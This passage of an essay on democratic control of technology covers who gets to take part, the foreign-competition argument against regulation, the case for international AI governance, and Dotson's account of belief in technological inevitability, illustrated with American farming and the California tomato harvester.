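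Participation can also favor the people best able to participate. Companies can afford to send somebody to every workshop, but farmworkers usually can't. Activists don't always resemble the people they speak for, either. The sociologist Steven Epstein found that the leading AIDS treatment activists were mostly white, educated men, although the disease also affected many women, drug users and poor people. The Danish board avoided some of these problems by choosing a mixed panel itself. But somebody still had to pick the subject and pay for the conference, and politicians could ignore the report.

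Factory owners argued against the Factory Bill in 1844 by warning of foreign competition, and industries have used the same argument ever since. Its strength depends on the product and where it is sold. American steamboat owners on the Mississippi could install safer boilers without losing business to foreign competitors, because no foreign steamboat could take over their routes. A country can also make imported cars meet the same safety rules as domestic ones. But it can't protect its firms this way when the product is a weapon or when they sell mainly abroad. Restrictions chosen by its citizens may then only move the work to other countries.

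There is a case for making some decisions about technology internationally. On 30 October 2026, Catholic World News reported, Pope Leo XIV told a group of AI scientists that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, and that people need institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice. He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. Many governments would accept that principle but soon disagree about which decisions it covers and how closely a human must supervise them. Settling this would take the kind of international body that rival governments find hard to set up.

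### Dotson on belief in inevitability

Dotson asks why the public steers technology hardly any more than it did before, despite decades of work on these methods. Part of his answer is that most people do not believe the public can steer it. He calls technological determinism a "governing mentality", a set of half-conscious assumptions that shapes what people think politics is for. If citizens and officials assume the next technology is coming anyway, they will think a government's job is to help everyone adapt. Nobody then examines the technology or proposes an alternative, so it arrives unopposed and reshapes society, which seems to confirm that it was inevitable.

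His example is American farming. In the mid-twentieth century, officials and companies used the new word "agribusiness" to present large industrial farms as the natural next stage. Farm policy shifted towards supporting them, and people who now want smaller farms that use fewer chemicals have to contend with decades of subsidies as well as the idea that industrial farming is the natural next stage.

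The circle Dotson describes is plausible, but the example does not show how much the belief contributed to the outcome. Large farms and their suppliers had money and political allies, and might have won the same subsidies without it. Dotson himself thinks that belief in inevitability lasts partly because daily life seems to confirm it. A person whose bank has closed its last branch has fairly good evidence that nobody was going to consult her about the decision.

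People who reject the belief can lose too. In 1979 lawyers for California farmworkers sued the University of California for spending public money on machines, such as the tomato harvester, that helped a few large growers. In 1987 a judge ordered the university to make sure its research took account of small farmers, but an appeals court overturned the order in 1989. By then machines had been picking nearly all of California's canning tomatoes for about twenty years.
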